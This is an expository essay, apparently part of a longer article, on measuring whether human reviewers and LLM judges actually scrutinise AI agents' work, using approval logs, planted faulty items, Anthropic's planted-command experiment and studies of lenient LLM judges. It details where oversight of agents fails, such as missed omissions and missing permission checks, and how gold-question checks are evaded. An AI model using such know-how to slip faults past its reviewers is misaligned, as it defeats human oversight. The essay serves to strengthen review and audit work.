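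Yu and colleagues favor habituation mainly because comments fell by 22%. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate held steady wrote about as many as before. But inline comments mostly record objections and questions, so better code would have produced the same pattern, with equally attentive reviewers commenting less and approving more. Comments are better evidence when present, because a remark about a particular line shows that somebody read it, whereas the absence of a remark could mean that nobody read the line or that it was fine.

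Median review time rose from 3.9 hours in the early half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the late half, whereas one might expect people who had stopped looking to take less time. Review time is measured from when the agent opened the pull request, so it includes the time the request spent waiting. Yu and colleagues suggest that backlogs grew and that reviewers inspected less actively after the longer wait, but GitHub does not record how long anyone spent reading.

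The largest gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody measured code quality. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and if their work got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The fall in change requests from 11.2% to 5.6% is consistent with either better code or less careful review. The table below treats a request for changes as a rejection and uses invented catch and false-alarm rates.

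| | Early reviews | Late reviews, if the code improved | Late reviews, if the reviewer slackened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pull requests | 12.5% | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Bad pull requests that get past the reviewer, as a share of all | 2.5% | 1.1% | 8.1% |

The log would be identical in the last two columns, but about seven times as much bad code would get past the reviewer in the second case. A team needs to know what happened to the code afterwards to tell which case applies. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers their own approval trend next to the defects found later.

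### Time per item

Very short review times are the strongest evidence of vacuous approval in a log, because some items cannot be read in the time recorded. The best-known example is from US health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, March 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program had already picked out claims in which the treatment did not match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors could sign the denials in batches.

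Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added nothing to the program's decisions, whether those decisions were right or wrong. If the program's list was correct, most of the denials may have followed Cigna's rules. The company defended the process as a simple way to speed up routine claims, and pointed out that it applied only after patients had received care.

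Most logs are less clear-cut. A developer who approves a command in two seconds may have followed the agent's work on screen and known what was coming, or she may have typed the same command many times herself. It matters more whether her approval time varies with the difficulty of the item. At four words a second, a brisk reading pace, a five-word command takes just over a second to read and a 300-word script takes 75 seconds. If her median approval time is two seconds for both, she isn't reading the scripts. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. In an example from the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a person checking photographs needs less time to confirm that one shows somebody driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

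A long approval time is very weak evidence of careful review. A prompt may stay open for twenty minutes because the reviewer is reading it closely or because they have left their desk, and reviewers who learn that their employer is timing them can wait before they click.

### Overrides

When a machine makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, the log shows how often the person overrules the machine. VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how much the officers were judging for themselves. If the system is right 95% of the time, an ideal reviewer would agree with it in 95% of cases.

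Reviewers may also agree because they have to. From 2014 to 2019 Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, unclear guidelines and local managers who discouraged or even prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. Because such managers keep the override rate low, it can't be used to judge whether advisers noticed the errors.

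The accuracy of a reviewer's overrides is more informative than their number. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrules it 50 times. If she chooses cases at random, only two or three of her overrides will be right, since 5% of the system's results are wrong. If 30 are right, she has caught 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overturned 20 of its 950 correct results, about 2%. Her discrimination, the difference between these two rates, is 0.58, and the auditor can calculate it without planting test cases in her queue.

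It is hard to find out which overrides were right. If officers raise a woman's risk score and protect her, and no further attack follows, either the protection worked or she did not need it. Banks have a similar problem with rejected loan applicants, who never get the chance to repay. An auditor who sees outcomes only for approved cases will learn which were wrongly approved, but not which of the other cases were wrongly rejected.

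### Long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues also recommend "streak audits", in which a second person inspects the work whenever one reviewer has approved many items in a row. How long a streak must be to be informative depends on how often the reviewer normally approves. If a reviewer approves 97% of items and each verdict is independent of the last, the chance that any given 100 verdicts are all approvals is 0.97^100, or about 5%. She will complete a streak of 100 about once every 670 decisions on average, or roughly every seven working days if she answers 100 prompts a day. A rule that flagged streaks of 100 would therefore flag every such reviewer repeatedly, however carefully she worked.

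The same rule makes more sense for code review. At the 42% approval rate in the latest tenth of the pull-request reviews, ten approvals in a row would occur by chance about once in 9,000 reviews. But an agent may open twenty nearly identical pull requests in an afternoon, each updating one library to its latest version, and a reviewer who has checked the first few properly can reasonably approve the rest. An auditor should look at what the items in a run have in common before judging the reviewer.

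### What regulators accept as real review

Data-protection law gives organisations a reason to care about vacuous approval of decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan or a job. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The restriction does not apply if a human takes part in the decision, so regulators have had to define what counts as taking part. Most approvals in a coding session fall outside these rules because they do not decide anything about a person.

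European data-protection authorities answered this question in guidelines published in 2017. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, summarises them as requiring meaningful human involvement, with Article 22 still applying if the reviewer merely rubber-stamps the scores. *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, an account of the draft by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, adds that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data. Rijo also describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose staff almost never depart from the score would presumably find it hard to deny drawing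 strongly on it.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, the largest fine so far under Article 22. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that worked on the case, explains that the decisions involved no human intervention. The fine therefore did not depend on how good a review has to be. Uber has appealed, and it maintains that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to the question of review quality in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber. It found that the company had not shown its staff's part in some deactivations to be much more than a symbolic act.

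Since 5 February 2026, British law has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions about people by machine alone if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. A vacuous human review is therefore less likely to make a decision unlawful there, but an organisation that relies on one still owes people those safeguards. The statutory test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the regulator expects. The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, have the ability and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The ICO expects this for every decision, so occasional spot checks do not count, and it tells organisations to record how the human took part. This guidance is a consultation draft from March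 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

None of these authorities names an approval rate above which review stops counting. The ICO came closest in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations to monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement is therefore a reason to ask for other evidence of assessment, which a log of clicks and times does not contain. A usable record would show which documents the reviewer opened and why she agreed. The EDPS suggests, in advice it does not present as legal interpretation, that auditors consider whether reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Agreement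 would then be much harder to attribute to deference.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's situation more directly. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament (2026) voted in June to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and the delay became law in July. Even once it applies, reviewers could have everything Article 14 requires and still approve every item without reading it.

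## Planting known-bad items in a human review queue

An approval log doesn't record whether each item was good. An auditor can test the reviewer without waiting for an accident by putting items of known quality into the queue and recording what the reviewer does with them. If the reviewer rejects 12 of 30 planted bad items and 1 of 30 planted good ones, her catch rate is 40%, her false-alarm rate is about 3%, and her discrimination, the difference between the two, is 0.37.

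### Threat image projection

Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so ordinary work does not reveal whether a security officer would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual share as 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a threat image. If it had, she inspects the bag again without the image. The idea predates airport screening. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) notes that the psychologist Donald Broadbent was already discussing it in 1964 for people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods.

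Buser and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 officers. The airport also ran covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and officers caught 79% of these. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Scores on planted images therefore predict performance on real objects. But officers caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who scores 90% on projections to catch 90% of actual threats.

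Part of the reason is probably that many projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them, and the officers judged 34% unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of projections onto bags. An officer who learned to spot unrealistic projections would score well without getting better at finding bombs.

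The airport's records also lack a false-alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle of liquid. An officer who pressed the button for every bag would therefore have had a perfect score. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete pre-recorded images of bags, including harmless ones, but they work only where the officer can't see the real bag.

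### Choosing the faults and hiding them

Companies that pay online workers to label data use the same method, mixing questions with known answers, called gold questions, in with the ordinary ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on one platform, Figure Eight. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions, and one in every ten questions after that was gold. They had to answer at least 70% of the gold questions correctly.

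To test a review of AI output, an auditor should choose faults based on the harm the review is meant to prevent, since the test only measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of faults planted in it. Past incidents and defects found after approval are good sources. The set should include omissions as well as incorrect content. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. Human reviewers also have little to notice when a line of code is missing.

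Planting only obvious faults makes the test too easy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular problem. Those people would have looked like good reviewers in a test where every planted fault crashed the program.

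Each fault also has to be indisputable. A second expert should confirm, from the same screen the reviewer will see, that the item ought to be rejected. Otherwise the auditor may record a miss when the reviewer was right.

How well planted items are disguised also matters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared gold questions that looked like ordinary work with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. In a test with 90 annotators, those who failed a disguised question did worse on the rest of the job than those who passed. The gap was narrower for the obvious checks, which mostly show that an annotator is paying minimal attention.

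The easiest way to disguise a bad code change is to take a real one from the same agent and alter one thing in it, leaving the agent's style and description alone. It should arrive at a normal hour and belong to a task the reviewer would expect. A planted command that has nothing to do with the agent's current job will stand out to anyone who is following the work, and so will a prompt that takes half a second longer than usual to appear. (Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine officers whether a lag or a noise ever gave a projection away, and all nine said no.)

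Even a well-disguised planted item becomes recognizable if it is reused too often. Gold questions are expensive to write, so companies keep the set small and show each one to many workers. Checco and colleagues found that workers can identify the gold questions by pooling what they have seen. In simulations based on the logs of real jobs, workers who did this and answered only the suspected gold questions carefully still cleared the 70% mark. Engineers who share an office can also compare notes. An auditor should therefore retire a planted item once a few people have seen it, and build a large enough set to allow for that.

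### Known-good twins

Planted bad items measure the catch rate but not the false-alarm rate, so the auditor needs to plant good items as well. Each good item should closely resemble a bad one. If the bad item deletes a folder that holds the only copy of some customer records, the good one might delete a folder of temporary files that the next build will recreate. A reviewer who rejects anything containing the word "delete" will reject both, so her discrimination on that pair is zero. If the good items contained nothing that looked risky, the same reviewer would appear to discriminate well.

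The twins also help when reviewers can tell that an item is planted. If half of the planted items are fine, reviewers still have to read each one to decide whether to approve it. Checco and colleagues similarly recommend spreading the right answers to multiple-choice gold questions evenly over the options.

### Running the test

The auditor should assign planted items to reviewers at random and spread them over the whole working session, because reviewers may become less alert as it goes on. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of projected threats in which officers with a heavy workload began to miss more after ten minutes. The auditor should keep the list of planted items from reviewers and from anyone who might mention the test to them.

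A planted item must be harmless even if everyone approves it. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt that its testers saw, so their approval never ran the dangerous command. For code changes, a program can block every planted item from being merged after the verdict. The fault can also use a fake password or a server that doesn't exist, provided the reviewer can't tell. If the auditor added a fault to a genuine change, someone has to review the clean version afterwards, as the airport officers do with the bag.

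Before the test begins, the auditor should decide which responses count as a catch. Rejecting the item or asking for changes would normally count. Raising a concern in a comment but still approving the item should not, because the item would have gone ahead.

Suppose twenty engineers together review 400 of an agent's code changes a day. An auditor adds ten planted changes a day for thirty working days, half of them bad and half of them good twins, so about 2.4% of what the engineers see is planted. These are the invented results:

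| Fault | Bad changes rejected | Good twins rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes customer records | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.66 |
| Writes a password to a log file | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.36 |
| Omits a permission check | 5 of 50 (10%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.06 |
| All faults | 60 of 150 (40%) | 6 of 150 (4%) | 0.36 |

The team's review is a safeguard against deleted records, but its approvals are close to vacuous for missing permission checks. The overall figure of 0.36 doesn't show this difference, and it depends on the auditor's choice to plant the three faults in equal numbers. If most of the agent's real mistakes are missing checks, the team catches far fewer than 40% of them.

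After the test, the auditor should show each engineer the items she missed and remove the planted verdicts from any statistics the company keeps on its agent or its staff. At airports, officers get this feedback immediately, which helps them learn. But immediate feedback also reveals that a test is under way, so an auditor who wants to measure ordinary behaviour will usually wait until the end.

### How many items the test needs

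Small tests can show that a reviewer is failing, but they measure her catch rate only roughly. If she catches none of n planted bad items, her true catch rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation known as the rule of three. For example, if she misses all 30 planted items, her catch rate is probably below about 10%. With a catch rate of p, her chance of missing all 30 is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%.

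When the reviewer catches some of the items, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted items the reviewer caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If she catches 5 of 10, the interval for her true catch rate runs from 24% to 76%, so she could be missing anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters of the bad items.

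| Bad items planted | Catch rate if she catches none | Catch rate if she catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 26% | 24% to 76% |
| 30 | below 10% | 33% to 67% |
| 100 | below 3% | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | below 1% | 45% to 55% |

Vacuity depends on the difference between the rejection rates for bad and good items, and both rates are uncertain. Suppose a reviewer rejects 6 of 30 bad items (20%) and 1 of 30 good ones (3%). If she had scattered her seven rejections at random over the sixty items, six or more would have landed on bad ones about 5% of the time, so the difference is less clear than it looks. Smaller differences take many more items to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13.6% and 3%, an auditor needs about 105 items of each kind, and for 5% against 3%, about 1,500.

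Few individual reviewers will see that many, so most tests can only measure a team's performance. In the example above, each engineer saw seven or eight bad changes. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) mentions a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which would mean 30 for someone who reviews 900 items. Thirty is enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped reading, but too few to tell whether a reviewer catches 40% or 60% of bad items.

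Ranking colleagues against one another is harder still. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of officers' scores, meaning the share of the variation between officers that reflects real differences and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

so doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to 0.82. In the first six months of their data, it took 93 projected threats per officer to reach 0.7, which is acceptable as a first indication, and 159 to reach 0.8, the least they recommend when the score has consequences for the person. By the last six months the same levels took 189 and 324, because nearly everyone was catching most of the projections and there was little left to tell officers apart. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate nears 90%.

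Some review queues are too short for planted items to give quick results. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. If one in 25 of the transcripts people read were a planted bad one, they would see two a week and need 15 weeks to see 30.

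### Anthropic's planted command

In its August 2026 experiment with hired testers, Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per person but made up for that by using 1,053 people. It also ran its auto mode classifier on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier stopped, so the rest of the two-by-two table can be worked out by subtraction.

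| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 15.8%, and the classifier caught 89%. Having both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point to what the classifier did alone. They rejected 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people as well, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that a human reviewer will pick up what the machine misses. (Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands from these sessions the classifier would have blocked, and its 89% can't show discrimination without that.)

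The experiment had no harmless counterparts to the planted prompts, so the nearest substitute for the testers' false-alarm rate is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users reject in ordinary work. Testers caught 13.6% of the planted prompts overall. Subtracting the 3% gives a discrimination score of about 0.11, which is weak. After 50 or more prompts, they caught 5%, which is almost no discrimination.

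However, the 3% comes from customers working on their own projects, and the 13.6% comes from hired testers working on somebody else's. If the testers refused only 1% of harmless commands, then even the late 5% shows that a few of them were reading, but if they refused 5%, the late approvals were vacuous. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often the same testers refused harmless commands in their sessions.

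Because each tester saw only one planted item, the results also can't show whether one tester in seven was careful throughout or all of them were careful about one time in seven. An employer could respond to the first case by learning from the careful testers, and to the second by redesigning the prompts. The fall in the catch rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later is similarly ambiguous, because the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who never read the prompts. In that case, fatigue would not explain all of the fall.

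The 13.6% figure could be either too low or too high an estimate for working engineers. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which would make them more careless than engineers whose own files are at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a swapped-in command probably clashed with what the agent was doing, which should have made it easier to notice. Anthropic was also studying its own product, so the result would be more convincing if an outside group repeated the test, with harmless twins, on engineers working in their own code.

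### Noticing an error and acting on it

A much smaller experiment did measure false alarms. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw an LLM judge's score for each quality, with its reasons, said how far they agreed and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered 34 of the judge's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. Although they had designed the errors with care, they later threw out 8 of the 34, almost a quarter, either because the participants' own scores gave no clear answer or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone.

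The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining 26 errors and with 10% of the scores that the judge had got about right. The difference between these rates gives a discrimination of 0.34, so their approval was far from vacuous. They caught larger errors more often (29% of those off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four). They also did somewhat better when the altered score was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%).

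The experts seldom changed their own ratings, though. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score. An auditor who looked only at revisions would have put discrimination at 0.04 and concluded that the experts couldn't tell planted errors from sound scores.

In this set-up, leaving a rating unchanged was often the right thing to do. The experts had recorded their own scores before they saw the judge's, so someone who spotted a planted error had no reason to change their score, and only 17% of the revisions that followed a planted error moved towards it. Doing nothing would be a failure in a workflow where the machine's score stands unless somebody overrides it, because an expert who disagrees but does not act has approved the error, even if she would report her disagreement in a questionnaire.

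The exact percentages may be unreliable because a single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the judge's comments, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

### How the test changes the reviewers

Planting bad items makes them more common in the queue, and people catch a larger share of bad items when they see them more often. Airports want this effect, but it is a nuisance for an auditor because the catch rate during the test may be higher than it was the week before. In the example of the twenty engineers, if one genuine change in a thousand is bad, they would normally see two bad changes a week, compared with 27 during the test.

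Feedback on planted items changes behaviour further. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid online workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs and tried five standard ways to improve the results, including bonuses and higher pay for crowded pictures. The only one that worked was inserting gold questions and telling workers how they had done on them. The best version, which added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by about 7%.

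An auditor can plant so few items that nobody notices, as Anthropic did with its single command, and pool the results over many people. Alternatively, the auditor can keep planting items permanently at a low rate, as airports do, so that the measured catch rate reflects reviewers' normal working conditions and the extra alertness becomes a benefit of the programme. An organisation that stops planting after a good result should not assume that the result still holds.

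If planting is permanent and nearly every bad item turns out to be a test, reviewers may come to treat the real ones as tests too. Buser and colleagues mention a related worry that officers who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional threat. Similarly, an engineer who assumes a leaked password is a test might reject the code without telling anyone to change the password. Reviewers should therefore report every bad item as if it were real, and the auditor can then tell them if it was a test.

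Some employers will hesitate to deceive their staff, but Britain's regulator, the ICO, accepts that this can be legitimate. Its *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. But Checco and colleagues cite research linking electronic surveillance at work with lower trust in management and, in some cases, less effort, so a test that staff resent could make their reviews worse.

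Most of the deception in planting items is unnecessary. The airport officers in Buser and colleagues' data knew that the system was testing them, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. An employer can announce that some items will be planted, explain how it will use the results, and withhold only which items are planted. It should also be slow to punish anyone for a low score. Seven or eight planted items give almost no information about one engineer, and tying money to a pass mark gives people a reason to aim just above it, as Liu and colleagues show mathematically for paid annotators.

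## Testing whether an LLM judge can say no

Auditors can test LLM judges with planted items too, and can use far more of them than with human reviewers, because a model doesn't get tired or discuss the items with colleagues. Few people run such tests, though. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge had explicitly checked it against human judgment.

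### Building the test

The auditor needs a set of items that experts have labelled good or bad, with a much larger share of bad items than the real work contains. If 7.5% of real items are bad, finding 100 bad ones by random sampling would mean labelling more than 1,300. Collecting bad items deliberately takes less labelling, and it doesn't distort the catch rate or the false-alarm rate, since neither depends on the mix of items. Extra bad items can make human reviewers more alert, but a judge that receives each item in a fresh conversation doesn't see the earlier ones.

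The test should use the same model, instructions and output format as the judge in service. Running each item several times shows how stable the verdicts are, but three runs of one item still count as one item. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, one model changed its verdict between identical runs in 17% of cases, while two others did so in about 1%.

Bad items often differ from good ones in ways that have nothing to do with the fault. They may be longer, for instance, or come from a weaker model, and a judge could separate the two groups on that basis alone. Matched pairs prevent this, much as good twins do in a human review queue. The auditor takes a good item, makes a copy with a single fault, and submits each version separately. These are invented results for 100 pairs:

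| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Rejects only the bad version | 30 |
| Rejects both | 15 |
| Approves both | 52 |
| Rejects only the good version | 3 |

Across 100 pairs, the judge rejected 45 bad versions and 18 good ones, so its catch rate is 45%, its false-alarm rate is 18% and its discrimination, the difference between the two, is 0.27. It rejected both versions in 15 pairs, only the bad version in 30 and only the good version in 3. The 15 pairs add equally to both rates and cancel out, so discrimination equals (30 − 3) ÷ 100. In 67 pairs, including those 15, the fault made no difference to the verdict. If the faults had no effect on the judge's verdicts, the other 33 pairs should have split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 3 towards rejecting the bad version would be less than one in a million. The judge clearly responds to the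 faults, although it misses more than half of them.

Any working judge should at least reject blank or irrelevant items. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave language models the correct answers to trivia questions and asked them to grade submitted answers. In some runs, they replaced every submitted answer with "Yes", with "Sure" or with a copy of the question. Some judges passed many of the one-word answers. One was Llama 2 70B, which had agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that such a judge grades the correct answer instead of the submitted one. When they submitted the correct answers word for word, many judges rejected some of them.

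A judge that fails these tests is not ready for use, but passing them proves little. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a similar gap in a study of 102 cases, which passed every check that used cloned answers but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

### Vacuity checks in formal verification

Hardware engineers face a precise version of this problem when they use a model checker, a program that determines whether a circuit design satisfies a stated property. Suppose the property is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. If the design never issues a request, the property holds and the model checker reports a pass, even if the acknowledgement circuit is broken. *LASA* (2025) gives the general form, which is that "if p, then eventually q" is vacuously true in any system where p never happens.

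Beer and colleagues proposed a test for vacuous passes. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls a pass vacuous with respect to some part of the property if replacing that part with anything else leaves the result unchanged. For the property "every request receives an acknowledgement", an engineer can replace "receives an acknowledgement" with something impossible. The new property holds only if there are no requests, so if it still passes, the original pass was no evidence that acknowledgements work. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that can be strengthened without failing.

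Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem.

A matched pair applies the same idea to an approval. If a judge approves a code change and still approves it after the auditor deletes the permission check, its approval did not depend on that check. The parallel is loose because a model checker covers every behaviour of the design, while a pair tests one fault in one item. A judge that misses one fault may catch the next, so an auditor needs many pairs before calling a judge's approvals vacuous.

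### The agreeableness study

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Each model wrote feedback to help the students fix their programs, and then all 14 models judged the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found that about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, either because the suggestion was wrong or because the comment referred to code the student had not written.

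Jain and colleagues treat "valid" as the positive result, so their true negative rate is the catch rate, and their true positive rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, a false-alarm rate below 4%, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness.

The table compares a judge exactly at those limits with a rule that approves everything, on 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid.

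| | Judge | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments accepted, of 925 | 888 | 925 |
| Invalid comments rejected, of 75 | 19 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Discrimination | 0.21 | 0 |
| Invalid share of accepted comments | 6.0% | 7.5% |

The judge is less accurate than approving every comment, because it wrongly rejects 37 valid comments while catching only 19 invalid ones. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, it would need to catch more than 49% of invalid comments to be more accurate than approving everything. Its approvals are still not quite vacuous, because it rejects invalid comments at about six times the rate of valid ones, and students would see somewhat fewer invalid comments with it than without it.

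Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and had a false-alarm rate of 16.2%, both the highest of any model. Its discrimination was 0.37, and its accuracy at this mix would be only about 82%. Its d′, which measures the ability to tell valid from invalid feedback separately from strictness, was about 1.1, the same as for the judge in the table. Gemini seems to have had a lower threshold for rejecting feedback, which suggests that much of the other models' leniency also came from their thresholds.

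Jain and colleagues then combined the 14 verdicts. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback because the individual judges were lenient. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, for a discrimination of 0.26. They chose four because it worked best on their labelled data, so another team would need its own labels to set the number.

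No voting rule could have done very well on these comments. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so even a rule that let any single judge veto a comment would have caught at most 74%. That rule would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58%.

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, mostly because a judge left out a field or misquoted the comment it was judging. An auditor should report these separately, since a pipeline that treats a missing verdict as an approval will approve those items even if the judge would have rejected them.

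The study covers one kind of task, and that task may make the judge unusually likely to agree. The judge saw a corrected program to compare with the student's, but the model that wrote the feedback also wrote that program, so a mistaken diagnosis could come with a matching fix. The models are also old. The newest included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

### Leniency in newer judges

More recent measurements still find more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, but less uniformly. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. A few models, including GPT-5.2, leaned toward rejection, catching more failures but also rejecting more successful runs. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models and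 found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best judges were acceptances of a wrong answer.

These ratios compare wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so they don't measure the share of bad items a judge misses. Suppose a judge makes 40 errors on 1,000 items, with 30 wrong acceptances and 10 wrong rejections, a ratio of three to one. If 50 of the items are bad, the judge catches 20 of them, or 40%. If 500 are bad, it catches 470, or 94%.

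Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on answers to 600 very hard exam questions. Each judge saw the verified answer and decided whether another model's answer was right. On average the judges were correct 96.5% of the time, and no combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort fell below 92.7%. These figures may slightly overstate accuracy, because a judge's verdict counted as correct if at least 90% of the test configurations agreed with it, so an error shared by nearly all of them would have been counted as correct.

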